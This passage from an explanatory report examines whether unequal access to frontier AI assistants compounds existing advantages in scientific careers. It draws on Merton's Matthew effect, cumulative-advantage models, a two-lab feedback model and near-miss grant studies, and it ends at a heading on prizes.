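# Does unequal access to frontier AI assistants compound existing advantages in research?

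## What the question means and what would count as an answer

Success in scientific research tends to bring more success. A grant pays for the staff and equipment behind the next result, and a familiar name on a paper attracts readers, citations and students. In the past few years, researchers have also come to differ in their access to AI, because the most capable systems are expensive to run and some organisations get them before others. Scholars disagree about whether this difference will widen the existing gaps in science, narrow them or leave them much as they were.

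Suppose two equally able researchers, Ines and Tomas, finished their doctorates in the same year. Ines has a top-tier subscription to an AI assistant and a budget for agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks without waiting for instructions at each step. Tomas has a free account with a weaker model and a daily limit. The budget matters as well as the model because, as *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out, every model call, simulation and round of debate between agents costs money, so somebody has to choose what to use the next one on. Ines can try forty approaches to a problem overnight and keep one, while Tomas has to guess which one is worth trying.

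Suppose Ines publishes more than Tomas next year. That alone says little about where the two will stand in ten years. For the gap to keep widening, all of the following would have to hold:

1. Ines turns her better access into more research, or better research, than Tomas produces.
2. Editors, funders and hiring committees reward the difference.
3. The reward improves her next round of work, because it buys more AI, or staff, data and colleagues.
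4. Tomas does not catch up in the meantime, for instance because next year's free account includes what Ines pays for now.

If rewards do not improve her later work, Ines may stay ahead, but her lead does not compound. Whether Tomas catches up depends on the access lag, the time between one group getting a capability and another getting an equivalent one. A six-month lag may matter little where a grant decision takes a year and its effects take three, but it matters a great deal if someone solves a famous open problem during those months. A study can confirm that AI makes people more productive without testing the other steps, such as whether rewards improve later work.

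### What the assistants do

A frontier AI assistant is a general-purpose AI model or agent, at or near the best capability available at the time, that a researcher uses for research. The standard rises as models improve, so Tomas can have a better assistant than anyone had two years ago and still lack a frontier one. The definition excludes specialised scientific models, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2.

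By December 2026 researchers use these assistants in most of the work they do on a computer. They give agents literature searches, database queries, analyses, data curation and grant proposals, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*. AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics, but drug discovery and experimental biology have not sped up nearly as much, Hall reported in September 2026 in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers some 207,000 research sessions with the company's Claude models. Data analysis was the most common use, at 33.7% of sessions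 on the general assistant and 48.1% on the programming agent Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Only 4.2% and 2.1% of those sessions, respectively, involved generating ideas and hypotheses, yet 68% of the scientists in the ChatGPT study used it to develop research ideas, according to OpenAI's summary of that study, also titled *Science at the Frontier*. These percentages are not directly comparable because Anthropic counted sessions and OpenAI counted people, and a scientist may ask for a research idea once a month but for help with code every day.

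How much this work is worth to a scientist is harder to establish. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week. The respondents came from online panels, so the sample may overrepresent frequent users. Hall adds that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the output. The average also doesn't compare a researcher who has the best tool with an equally able one who has the free tool, which is the comparison that matters here.

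### Advantage that persists and advantage that compounds

In his 1988 essay *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton described cumulative advantage as a process in which early advantages of training, position and resources bring further advantages, so that the gaps between scientists widen "until dampened by countervailing processes". He reasoned that such processes must exist because Harvard, Columbia and Rockefeller, despite their wealth and prestige, had gathered only about a third of the American Nobel laureates within five years of the prize.

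The Matthew effect is Merton's name for a narrower tendency, in which already recognised scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "unto every one that hath shall be given". In one of Merton's examples, R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby published two joint genetics papers back to back and alternated the order of their names. Lewontin was then much better known. Other scientists cited the paper with his name first about 525 times and the one with Hubby's name first about 310 times. The two men attributed the difference to the Matthew effect. They may be right, but the paper with Hubby's name first described a method and the other applied it to natural populations, and some readers may have had more use for the results.

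A gap can last for a whole career without compounding. Suppose Ines writes five papers a year and Tomas writes four. After ten years, her lead in total papers has grown from one to ten, although the yearly difference never changed. Her lead compounds only if it raises her later yearly output. For example, the extra paper might win her a grant that pays for a student, so that she writes six papers in year three and eight in year five while Tomas stays at four. Formal models of this process give different outcomes depending on how strongly each success contributes to the next. A growing total isn't enough to show compounding in data; earlier gains must also be linked to later ones.

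Bask and Bask (2015), in *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*, use "cumulative advantage" for the path of a single person and "Matthew mechanism" for the process that drives people's paths apart. In their terms, Ines and Tomas can both enjoy cumulative advantage while the gap between them shrinks, if Tomas starts lower and rises faster. Merton ties cumulative advantage to the gap itself, which is the sense that matters for inequality. Under either usage, a finding that scientists publish more once they take up AI shows that individuals gain, but not who gains most.

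### Access, use and returns

In *Fault Lines*, a chapter on quantitative social science, Eads and Dokshin distinguish three levels at which AI can produce inequality: access to the tools, use of them in research, and the recognition, status and resources gained from that use. They took these levels from sociological research on the internet, which had found that getting people online did not by itself equalize what they gained from it.

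An access gap is a difference in which models researchers can get, how much they can use them, or how early they get them. Matthew Sharp and colleagues distinguish the availability, quality and quantity of AI agents, and *Artificial Intelligence for the few*, an essay on affordability, adopts the same distinction. Timing also matters because in science whoever publishes first gets most of the credit. Prices, national restrictions and developers' release decisions all affect access. A use gap is a difference in how much, or how well, researchers with the same access use the models. A returns gap is a difference in the publications, citations, grants or jobs that researchers get from the same use.

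A gap in access does not always produce a matching gap in use. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, yet *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) estimated that scientists there used it 7.7% more than scientists elsewhere. By August 2023, about 12.6% of the preprints it examined (papers posted online before peer review) showed signs of ChatGPT. Scientists in the restricted countries probably found it easy to get around a block on a free chatbot. The same may not be true for Tomas, because a researcher who cannot pay for a week of agent time has no comparable workaround.

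Equal access does not guarantee equal use. Eads and Dokshin cite research in which women were about 25% less likely than men to use AI across regions, sectors and occupations. Women in these studies worried that others would see them as cheating or lacking expertise. By contrast, *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) reports that AI use in writing grew more among biomedical researchers who had faced higher barriers to publishing, including language. But authors who already published at a faster rate also increased their use more, especially in the non-English-speaking countries. So a gap between countries can close while another opens among researchers within the same country.

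Researchers who use AI more do not always benefit more from it. In *Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI?* (2025), Khan and colleagues conclude that Western authors benefit more from AI-enhanced writing, although authors elsewhere have adopted it at least as readily. Eads and Dokshin suggest that AI can substitute for fluent English but not for the editorial and reviewing positions that decide whose writing gets the benefit of the doubt. The citation evidence is less clear. Western authors already lost more citations than Eastern ones for prose that scored as more "human-like" before ChatGPT existed, and the change in this extra penalty afterwards was not statistically significant. Part of the apparent benefit of AI may therefore come from writing in a particular style.

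### Research designs

Researchers with better AI tools often also have more money and better-known colleagues, so simply comparing users with non-users mixes the effect of the tool with the effects of other advantages. Investigators can separate these effects in several ways.

In a randomised experiment, investigators decide by lot who receives the tool. With enough participants, the groups start out alike apart from chance differences, so a later difference too large to be chance is evidence that the tool had an effect. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Lehmann and colleagues (2025) in which people learned programming with or without a language model. Average learning was the same in both groups, but students who asked the model for solutions covered more material and understood less of it, whereas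 students who asked for explanations deepened their understanding. An experiment like this can show whether a tool helps and whom it helps, but if it ends after a few weeks, it cannot show whether the help advanced anyone's career.

A near-miss comparison, or regression discontinuity, compares people just above and just below an existing cut-off. When a funder scores applicants and funds everyone above a cut-off, applicants within a fraction of a point of it on either side are very similar, so a sharp difference in their later careers is probably due to the grant. Bol and colleagues (2018) used this design to study early-career researchers in the Netherlands. According to Eads and Dokshin, applicants just above the cut-off received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as those just below it. Of the designs discussed here, this one comes closest to testing whether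 a reward brings further rewards. The result applies to people near the cut-off and may not apply to the strongest or weakest applicants.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a group that wasn't affected. For example, Italy's ban on ChatGPT ran from 31 March to 28 April 2023, while the service stayed open in Spain. An analyst could take the change in Italian researchers' output over those weeks and subtract the change in Spanish researchers' output. If output fell by 3% in Italy and rose by 2% in Spain (invented figures), the estimated effect is a loss of five percentage points. The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the countries and anything that affected both equally, such as a conference deadline. The estimate is misleading if output in the two countries was already diverging, so careful researchers show the trend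 before the event as well as after it.

### Detecting AI in text

Outside experiments, investigators first have to find out who used AI, and authors rarely disclose it. Castellacci and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose AI use. Many studies therefore infer AI use from the wording of papers.

Bao and colleagues took abstracts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, had ChatGPT polish them, and used both versions to train four standard text classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. The classifiers learned features of the polished versions, such as the overuse of "delve" and "intricate". Each classifier then estimated the probability that a new abstract had been processed by ChatGPT, and the researchers counted the abstract as AI-assisted if the four estimates averaged more than one half.

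Such a method can flag text that a person wrote unaided (a false positive) or miss text that AI helped to write (a false negative). The classifier flagged between 2% and 4.5% of preprints from before ChatGPT, which is not negligible beside an estimate of 12.6%. The commercial detectors GPTZero and ZeroGPT seldom flagged human prose but missed much of the polished text. Suppose 100 of 1,000 abstracts are AI-assisted, and the classifier catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 3% of the other 900, which is 27. The total of 107 is close to the true number, but a quarter of the flagged abstracts were written without AI. An estimate for a whole country can still be accurate despite such errors, but a comparison of individual users with non-users will usually understate the difference between them. If errors are more common for one group, such as people writing in a second language, they can also skew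 the comparison. Bao and colleagues checked for this and found no significantly higher error rate in the restricted countries.

Even a good classifier trained to recognize the writing of GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, may miss text from later models that write differently. It also cannot use wording to detect help with code, calculations or ideas. Data analysis makes up a third to a half of the research sessions in Anthropic's logs, so a study of abstracts misses much of what would separate Ines from Tomas. Such a study also cannot show which of them paid for the better model.

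### What the studies count

Studies of scientific careers mostly count papers, citations, grants and jobs, because databases and CVs record them. None of these is the same as scientific progress. A paper may add nothing that lasts. Citations measure attention, which partly depends on fame. A grant is money for research and doesn't show what the research produced. Jobs are limited, so one researcher can get a post at another's expense with no change in scientific progress.

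Measures of research performance do not all move together. Castellacci and colleagues find that output per researcher has risen and that citations have shifted towards AI-assisted work, while measures of novelty and disruption (roughly, how far a paper sets a field on a new course) show no similar gain. They cite Hao and colleagues (2026), who analysed 41.3 million papers and found that scientists doing AI-augmented work published 3.02 times as many papers as others and received 4.84 times as many citations, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63%. These scientists may differ from others in many ways besides their use of AI, so the multiples should not be read as the effect of adopting it.

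The need for testing is another reason for the divergence, because a laboratory can produce ideas and drafts faster without establishing more facts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that experimental validation remains slow and expensive, and Codreanu and colleagues found that 41% of the scientists they surveyed had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

These counts are imperfect, but they are still the right measure for the narrower question of compounding, because funders and hiring committees rely on them. Publishing more papers than her competitors can win Ines her next grant, whether or not those papers advanced her field.

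## How a small early gap can grow, fade or stay constant

### Credit, citations and luck

In the early 1960s the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed Nobel laureates, and Merton drew on her interviews in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). The laureates repeatedly described famous scientists getting more credit than unknown ones for papers they wrote together and for discoveries they made independently. Merton named this the Matthew effect. One physicist recalled that when he was unknown, it irritated him to see a famous physicist get the credit for something he had also worked out. After he became famous, he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton saw a rough justice in this, but only scientists who become famous are compensated in this way. He trusted the laureates' accounts because the unfairness they described had benefited them. He had little more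 than anecdotes about how often journal editors and referees add to the effect.

Misplaced credit turns into cumulative advantage when it brings better working conditions. Merton argued that an honoured scientist gets more equipment, staff and money, and so has a better chance at the next discovery. He described the same process among universities. Six of them trained 22% of people with doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69% of the doctorate holders who later won a Nobel Prize. Those figures mix two effects, since famous universities attract the most promising students and also give them better laboratories.

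The historian of science Derek de Solla Price expressed the idea mathematically in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). He imagined a set of urns, each starting with one red ball and one black ball. Drawing red is a success, such as a citation, and adds another red ball to the urn. After n successes, the chance of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4. In the simplest version, drawing from an urn stops at the first black ball. Out of 1,000 identical urns, about 500 end with no successes, about 100 reach at least nine, and about ten reach at least 99. For citations, Price assumed that a paper's chance of getting the next one is proportional to the number it already has, plus one for publication itself. A paper with 19 citations is then twenty times as likely as an uncited paper to get the next one, even if the two are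 equally good.

In Price's urn model, a failure doesn't change the odds of later success. In an older model by the mathematician George Pólya, drawing a black ball, which represents failure, adds another black ball, so each failure makes the next more likely. Price thought his version fitted publication better because not publishing is a non-event. Which version applies to Tomas depends on where Ines's gains come from. If she wins extra citations, he can still do next year what he did this year, but if her new grant comes out of a fixed budget, he may lose his.

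Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023), in *Inferring Cumulative Advantage from Longitudinal Records*, proved that career records cannot show on their own whether early success causes later success. Take a Pólya urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball, where drawing red counts as a success and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour. After one success, the chance of a second is two thirds, because two of the three balls are now red. Now take a population in which past success has no effect, but people have fixed talents that give them chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone who succeeds on the first attempt also has a two-thirds chance of succeeding on the second, because people who succeed are more talented on average. The two processes produce every sequence of successes and failures with the same probability, so no statistical test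 on those sequences can tell them apart. The paper also proves that every model based on talent has an equivalent based on past success, and that the converse holds if the effect of talent can change over time.

Researchers can test Pólya's process against the talent model by looking at successes unrelated to talent. If a funder gave grants by lottery, the winners would later do better than the losers under Pólya's process but not under the talent model.

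The term "cumulative advantage" also covers several processes. Bask and Bask draw on a 2006 review by the sociologists DiPrete and Eirich, who held that such a process can magnify small differences and make it hard for those behind to catch up. *Do workers accumulate resources during continuous employment and lose them during unemployment* lists three mechanisms: people with more resources may earn a higher rate of return on them, people may spend longer in a good or bad position, or one position may lead to the next, as when schooling affects a later job. A study of 136 school classes, *Cumulative advantages and the emergence of social and ethnic inequality* (2012), distinguishes path-dependent advantage, in which a pupil's earlier results affect later ones, from status-dependent advantage, in which family background helps at every stage regardless of earlier results.

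Ines could have better AI because her papers helped her win a grant that pays for it, or because her university buys it for all its staff. Her later access depends on her earlier results only if the grant pays for it.

### A model of two labs

A simple model shows how differently these processes behave. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let d be the natural logarithm of Ines's research resources divided by Tomas's. If they have equal resources, d is 0. If d is 0.10 she has about 11% more, and if d is 0.69 she has twice as much. From one year to the next,

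d(t+1) = φ·d(t) + a(t)

Here φ (phi) is the share of the gap that carries over. It will often be below 1, because grants end, students leave and rivals learn from published results. The other term, a, is the advantage AI gives Ines that year.

Suppose φ is 0.8 and Ines gets a single advantage of 0.10. A fifth of the gap disappears each year, so it falls to 0.08, then 0.064, and after four years to about 0.04, by which time her lead has shrunk from 11% to 4%. If she gets the same advantage every year, the gap grows until it reaches 0.5, where the yearly loss of a fifth equals the yearly gain of 0.10. She then has about 1.65 times his resources. The National Academies' *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) makes a similar point about discrimination in hiring, evaluation, promotion and pay, where effects that look small at each stage can add up to a substantial difference.

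So far the advantage has come from outside, but if Ines uses her existing resources to buy better AI, it depends on the gap itself, and a = κ·d. The equation becomes d(t+1) = (φ + κ)·d(t), and the gap compounds only if φ + κ is greater than 1. If φ is 0.8, κ (kappa) must exceed 0.2.

The size of κ depends on access, use and returns together. Suppose that 10% more resources buy Ines 10% more AI, that 10% more AI raises her output by 3%, and that her funding rises in proportion to her output. Then κ is about 1 × 0.3 × 1, or 0.3, and the gap compounds. If everyone has the same subscription and cannot buy more, the first factor is zero, so κ is zero no matter how useful the AI is.

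The table below gives Ines's lead over Tomas in four cases, all with φ at 0.8 and a gap of 0.10 in the first year.

| Source of the advantage | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single advantage in year 1 | 11% | 4% | 1% | <1% | <1% |
| The same advantage every year | 11% | 40% | 56% | 64% | 65% |
| Bought with resources, κ = 0.1 | 11% | 7% | 4% | 1% | <1% |
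| Bought with resources, κ = 0.3 | 11% | 16% | 27% | 84% | 389% |

With κ at 0.1, Ines's resources give her an advantage every year, but the gap still closes. An entry in the *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management* describes business situations in which success leads to more success and the gap between early movers and imitators grows exponentially. In the two-lab model, the gap grows this way only when the feedback is larger than the yearly loss.

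The compounding case also starts slowly. After ten years Ines's lead is 27%, compared with 56% when she gets the same advantage every year, and the compounding lead does not become larger until year 18. A wide gap after ten years therefore does not prove compounding. The yearly changes are more informative, because they shrink in the second row and grow in the fourth.

One common test for compounding is whether inequality among researchers who started together increases as they age, as it should if gains rise with the level a researcher has already reached. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) groups researchers by years since the doctorate and compares the groups on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, for publications and coauthors. Rising inequality fits compounding, but it also fits the second row, where there is no feedback.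 The groups also contain different people, so a difference between generations could look like an effect of age.

Bask and Bask prefer to measure the process itself by its Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a very small distance between two paths grows or shrinks. In the two-lab model, this is the natural logarithm of φ + κ. It is about +0.10 a year when κ is 0.3, so the gap grows, and about −0.11 a year when κ is 0.1, so it shrinks.

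Feedback can widen the gap even when it is too weak to make it compound. Suppose Ines gets 0.10 every year from her university and her own resources add more, with κ at 0.1, so that φ + κ is 0.9. The gap then levels off at 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1, and she ends up with 2.7 times Tomas's resources, compared with 1.65 times without feedback. As φ + κ approaches 1, this limit rises very quickly, so the gap can become very large without ever compounding.

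A compounding gap cannot grow for ever either. Merton speculated about what might stop it. Talented young scientists may leave a department crowded with eminent ones. A rich university has to divide its money among many departments, so a poorer one can compete by concentrating on a few fields. Governments may also spread research money more widely for democratic reasons. In the model, these changes would lower φ or κ as the gap widens. The returns to AI may also fall if Ines runs out of analyses worth running.

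### A head start, a lag and a levelling tool

Suppose a developer gives Ines a new model a year before Tomas can get it, and after that year both always have the same models. In this case, the first row of the table, her advantage fades.

If the access lag stays constant, Ines always has models that Tomas will get later. Her yearly advantage depends on how much models improve during the lag. If a full year's improvement is worth 0.20 to her, a six-month lag gives her 0.10 a year, and her lead levels off at 65%. Cutting the lag to three months halves her yearly advantage and lowers her eventual lead to 28%. But if models improve twice as fast, a six-month lag gives her 0.20 a year, and she ends up with 2.7 times Tomas's resources. So even if we know how many months open-weight models trail the best closed ones, we also need to know how fast models are improving to judge how much that lag matters.

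AI can also help weaker researchers more, in which case *a* is negative. Suppose that Ines has a long-standing lead of 65%, which a larger group and better colleagues maintain by adding 0.10 to the gap each year. If AI takes off 0.04 a year, the gap settles at 0.3, a lead of 35%. If it takes off the full 0.10, the gap eventually closes. The effect has to continue every year, because the gain from a single year of catching up fades, as a single year's head start does.

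The sign of a depends on which tools each person has. Suppose the same assistant would raise Tomas's output by 20% and Ines's by 10%, perhaps because she already wrote good code. With equal access, a is about −0.09. If Ines has a more expensive version that raises her output by 25%, while Tomas keeps the ordinary one, a is about +0.04. An experiment that gives everyone the same tool would measure only the first value.

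### Races for priority

The discussion so far has assumed that resources grow smoothly, but scientific credit often goes to whoever is first. Merton traced the concern with priority to the way science treats property. Scientists give their results away by publishing them and keep only the recognition for finding them.

Suppose Ines's and Tomas's labs are working on the same problem, and each has a fixed chance of solving it on any given day, however long it has already been trying. The time to a discovery then follows an exponential distribution. If Ines's lab is twice as fast, its chance of solving the problem on any given day is twice that of Tomas's lab, so it is first two times in three. If it is ten times as fast, it is first ten times in eleven.

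Over many such races, the labs win in proportion to their speeds. Credit becomes more unequal than productivity when a single reward depends on several races. Suppose the two labs compete on nine problems and one job goes to whoever solves more of them first. Ines's lab is only twice as fast, but she gets the job about 86% of the time, or odds of almost six to one. She has the same odds on a single problem that takes five such steps in a row, because good luck on one step tends to cancel bad luck on another.

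Many scientific rewards are limited in this way. Merton said that those who just miss out occupy the "41st chair", after the French Academy, which had only 40 seats and never admitted Descartes, Molière or Proust. Someone in the 41st chair may be as good as the person in the 40th but get none of the honour. If Ines is also better known than Tomas, she can get most of the credit through the Matthew effect even when they finish at the same time.

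A short access lag can decide which lab solves a problem first if the new model lets labs solve it quickly. Suppose a problem is out of reach without a new model, and Ines's lab gets that model six months before Tomas's. If either lab would need six months on average to solve the problem with the model, Ines has a 63% chance of finishing before Tomas can start. If she hasn't finished by then, each is equally likely to finish first, so her overall chance of being first is about 82%. If the problem takes five years on average even with the model, the same lag gives her only a 55% chance.

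A temporary head start can therefore have a permanent effect if Ines uses it to win something that does not expire. Merton suggested that scientific reputation works like a ratchet, because scientists who reach a certain eminence seldom fall far below it, and a Nobel laureate remains one for life. So φ may be close to 1 for reputation but much lower for money, because equipment wears out and grants run out.

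### What stays scarce when AI makes some work cheap

AI can widen a gap even when everyone has the same model and uses it equally well, because it speeds up some parts of research more than others. Suppose a project takes Tomas 50 days of desk work (coding, analysis and writing) and 50 days in the laboratory. Ines needs the same time for desk work but, with better equipment, only 25 days in the laboratory. She finishes in 75 days and he finishes in 100, so she works 1.33 times as fast. Then both get an assistant that cuts the desk work to five days. Tomas now finishes in 55 days and Ines in 30, so she works 1.83 times as fast. Her lead grows because most of the remaining work is in the laboratory, where she has the advantage.

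AI would close the gap if Ines's advantage were in the desk work instead. Suppose the laboratories are equally good, but she has research assistants who halve the time she spends on code and drafts. Without AI, she again needs 75 days and he needs 100. If AI does the desk work in five days for both of them, each needs 55 days. The optimistic view that Eads and Dokshin examine rests on cases like this, in which AI replaces the assistants and methodological collaborators that only some researchers could afford.

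Some researchers doubt that AI assistants will equalize the field, because a skill loses value once everyone has it. If anyone can train a word embedding (a model that represents words as numbers), doing so adds little to a paper, and the credit goes to people who can build such models or judge whether they are sound. *Conversion Without Redistribution* (2026) similarly argues that AI makes it easier to turn research into a publishable manuscript but does not directly redistribute data, funding, networks, access to journals or reputation. AI can help a researcher with an exclusive dataset get more papers out of it, but it only speeds up the writing of existing results for researchers who lack such data.

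Readers' attention is scarce too. Merton expected reputation to count for more as the literature grew, because readers need some way to choose. He cited a study in which the author's identity accounted for 15 to 23% of psychologists' choices about what to read. Schrepel (2026), in *The Matthew Effect at Scale*, applies the same reasoning to AI. As drafts become easier to produce, submissions rise, but places in top journals and reviewers' time do not. Editors under pressure then rely more on what they already know about an author. In one of Schrepel's examples, a journal publishes a hundred articles a year and has been giving thirty places to newer scholars. If established authors send it more publishable papers, they can take most of those thirty places.

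An author's name affected how research was judged long before AI. Merton describes how a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science turned down a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh when his name was missing from it, then found merit in it after learning that he had written it. Using AI to review papers would not necessarily remove this bias. Schrepel cites tests in which three of four language models favoured well-known authors and all four favoured prominent institutions.

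Schrepel's argument is mostly a prediction, and part of it suggests that an early gap might not grow. He thinks AI multiplies the value of a sharp question and a good knowledge of the literature, and that neither depends on rank or career stage. Tomas could gain more than Ines if he has the better idea and somebody reads his paper. Even then, he needs a laboratory or data to test the idea, and AI helps with testing only if the test can run on a computer.

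### What the evidence has to supply

Applying the model to real scientists requires an estimate of φ, the share of an advantage that lasts. Near-miss comparisons for grants and prizes can provide one. The estimate has to be fairly precise, because a κ of 0.06 is enough for compounding when φ is 0.95, but κ must exceed 0.3 when φ is 0.7.

Measuring κ is harder because it requires following the loop from money to AI, AI to output, and output back to money. κ is the product of these three factors, so if each could be anywhere from half to twice its estimated value, κ could be anywhere from an eighth to eight times its estimate.

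Determining the sign of *a* requires both experiments that give everyone the same tool and comparisons of researchers using the tools they can actually get. The length of the access lag is useful only when considered with how fast models improve and how long problems take to solve.

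## Do early advantages in science really grow? Evidence from grants, prizes and citations

The evidence on φ, the share of a gap that carries over each year, comes mainly from comparing applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed, and from a similar study of a scientific honour. The studies below follow careers that began before AI assistants existed, so they show how long an advantage lasts in science without AI.

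### Money after a narrow win

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) followed applicants to the main Dutch grant scheme for young scientists. The scheme's first grant, the Veni, gives €250,000 to researchers who recently finished a doctorate. The funder ranks applicants and supports everyone above a strict cutoff. The study compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers, who had almost the same scores.

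Four years later, the narrow winners had received about €40,000 more than the narrow losers from four larger Dutch and European grant competitions. After eight years the gap was about €180,000, not counting the Veni itself. In the next Dutch competition, the mid-career Vidi, 26% of the narrow winners and 10% of the narrow losers won a grant. Ten to sixteen years after the first competition, 28% of the winners and 19% of the losers were full professors. Differences in ability are unlikely to explain this, because later funding did not differ significantly between any other neighbouring ranks.

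Publications and citations rose smoothly with an applicant's rank, before and after the competition, with no jump at the funding line. By these measures, the winners did not get ahead by producing more research. Bol and colleagues suggest that later reviewers gave applicants credit for having won the earlier grant, or that winners had more time and resources to write a good second proposal.

The gap's growth from €40,000 to €180,000 may reflect larger grants later in a career as well as compounding. A Vidi is worth up to €800,000, and the largest European grant in the comparison up to €2 million, so the same difference in the chance of winning is worth more euros later on. The gap in the chance of winning shrank from 100 percentage points in the first competition, which one group won and the other lost, to 16 in the second. A head start of €250,000 led to a further €180,000 within eight years,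 less than the head start itself, although the gap was still widening when the data ended.

The effect of a grant may be smaller elsewhere. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with nearly 110,000 applications to six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom. Among all applicants, 26% of those who won an early-career grant later won another from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who lost. Near the funding line the figures were 20% and 18%, and they estimated a probability of about 9% that winning had no positive effect. In Luxembourg the difference was very large (46% against 14%), while at Canada's health research agency the near-miss applicants did better than the winners (50% against 38%). Most of these funders have no strict cut-off, so Traag and colleagues had to estimate where the line lay. The Dutch study has the cleaner design, but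 the pooled result is probably a better guide to what one early grant does in other countries.

A British study also found that grant winners raised more money without publishing more. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) covers 814 applicants who reached the final stage for early-career awards from the UK's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016. Winners and losers were weighted to match on age, earlier funding, publications and other recorded characteristics. The winners later raised more research income, but overall they had no more publications or citations than the losers. Among women, winners received more citations than losers, while among men there was no clear difference. The estimates for women and men are only about 1.7 standard errors apart, so the contrast could be due to chance. The weighting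 also cannot correct for anything the funder didn't record, such as how promising a project looked to the panel.

### Applying again

Only 40% of the Dutch applicants who narrowly lost applied for the next grant, the Vidi, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. Bol and colleagues found that applicants leaving academia or moving abroad did not explain the difference.

A rough estimate from the published percentages is that between a third and a half of the 16-point gap came from losers not applying. Among those who applied, 25% of the losers (10 out of 40) and 44% of the winners (26 out of 59) won a Vidi. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won one, closing the gap by five points. If the additional applicants had succeeded as often as the winners did, the gap would have closed by eight points. The true share could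 be lower, because the losers who didn't apply may have had weaker projects.

Traag and colleagues attribute even more of the effect to winners being more likely to apply again. They used a statistical model to infer each applicant's quality from review scores and citations, then compared funded and unfunded applicants of the same inferred quality. An average applicant had a 36% chance of applying again within five years after a win and a 29% chance after a loss. Earlier funding did not raise reviewers' scores for later proposals. This is hard to reconcile with the Dutch figures, where winners who applied also succeeded more often. Reviewers at the two funders may give different weight to past grants. The data cover only repeat applications to the same funder. Someone who loses in Vienna and then wins a grant in Berlin is counted the same as someone who gave up, so the model may overstate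 how much rejection discourages people.

It is unclear why rejection discourages people. A reviewer of the replication, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, suggested that some researchers take one rejection to mean that the whole agency dislikes their work, although different reviewers would probably read their next proposal. The evidence for this is only anecdotal, but if this reaction is common, part of the Matthew effect in funding comes from applicants reading too much into a decision that was close to random.

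### Do setbacks make researchers better?

Some evidence suggests that early losers overtake winners. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) studied junior scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for an R01 research grant between 1990 and 2005. These grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. The study compared 561 applicants who narrowly won with 623 who narrowly missed. Beforehand, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of eleven measures, including past publications and the standing of their institutions.

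Over the next ten years, the two groups published about the same number of papers per person. But in the first five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The difference was similar in the second five years.

These figures cover only scientists who stayed active in the NIH system by applying for or receiving later grants. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing from that system over ten years by 12.6 percentage points. If the weaker scientists left, the remaining near-miss group would look better even if rejection had improved nobody.

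Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the winners with the fewest hits and the most other papers until the same share of each group remained. This made the remaining winners look as good as possible, yet the near-miss group still produced hits at a higher rate. They concluded that selection explains at most part of the difference, and that some people probably learned from failure or worked harder because of it.

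Their test is sound if everyone who stayed after losing would also have stayed after winning. Traag and colleagues used a simulation to show how it can fail otherwise. Suppose 100 winners and 100 losers are equally good as groups. Only the best ten losers apply again, while 20 winners apply again regardless of how good they are. To make the groups equal in size, an analyst removes the worst ten of those 20 winners. The ten who remain are the better half of an ordinary group, so on average they rank at about the 75th percentile. The ten losers rank at about the 95th on average, so they look much better even though losing didn't change anyone's work.

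The six-funder data point towards selection. Among applicants near the funding line who reapplied five years later, the losers' papers in between had received 6.35 times the average citations for their field and year, compared with 3.90 times for the winners' papers. The difference disappeared when Traag and colleagues also included applicants near the line who didn't reapply. It also disappeared for every funder among people who reapplied after ten years. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that the five-year result seems to come from a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund.

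None of this re-examines the NIH records, where most near-miss applicants may have stayed for reasons unrelated to their citations, so failure may still have had some benefit there. But anyone advising a rejected applicant should weigh a disputed gain in citations against a well-documented higher risk of dropping out.

### Attention after a prize

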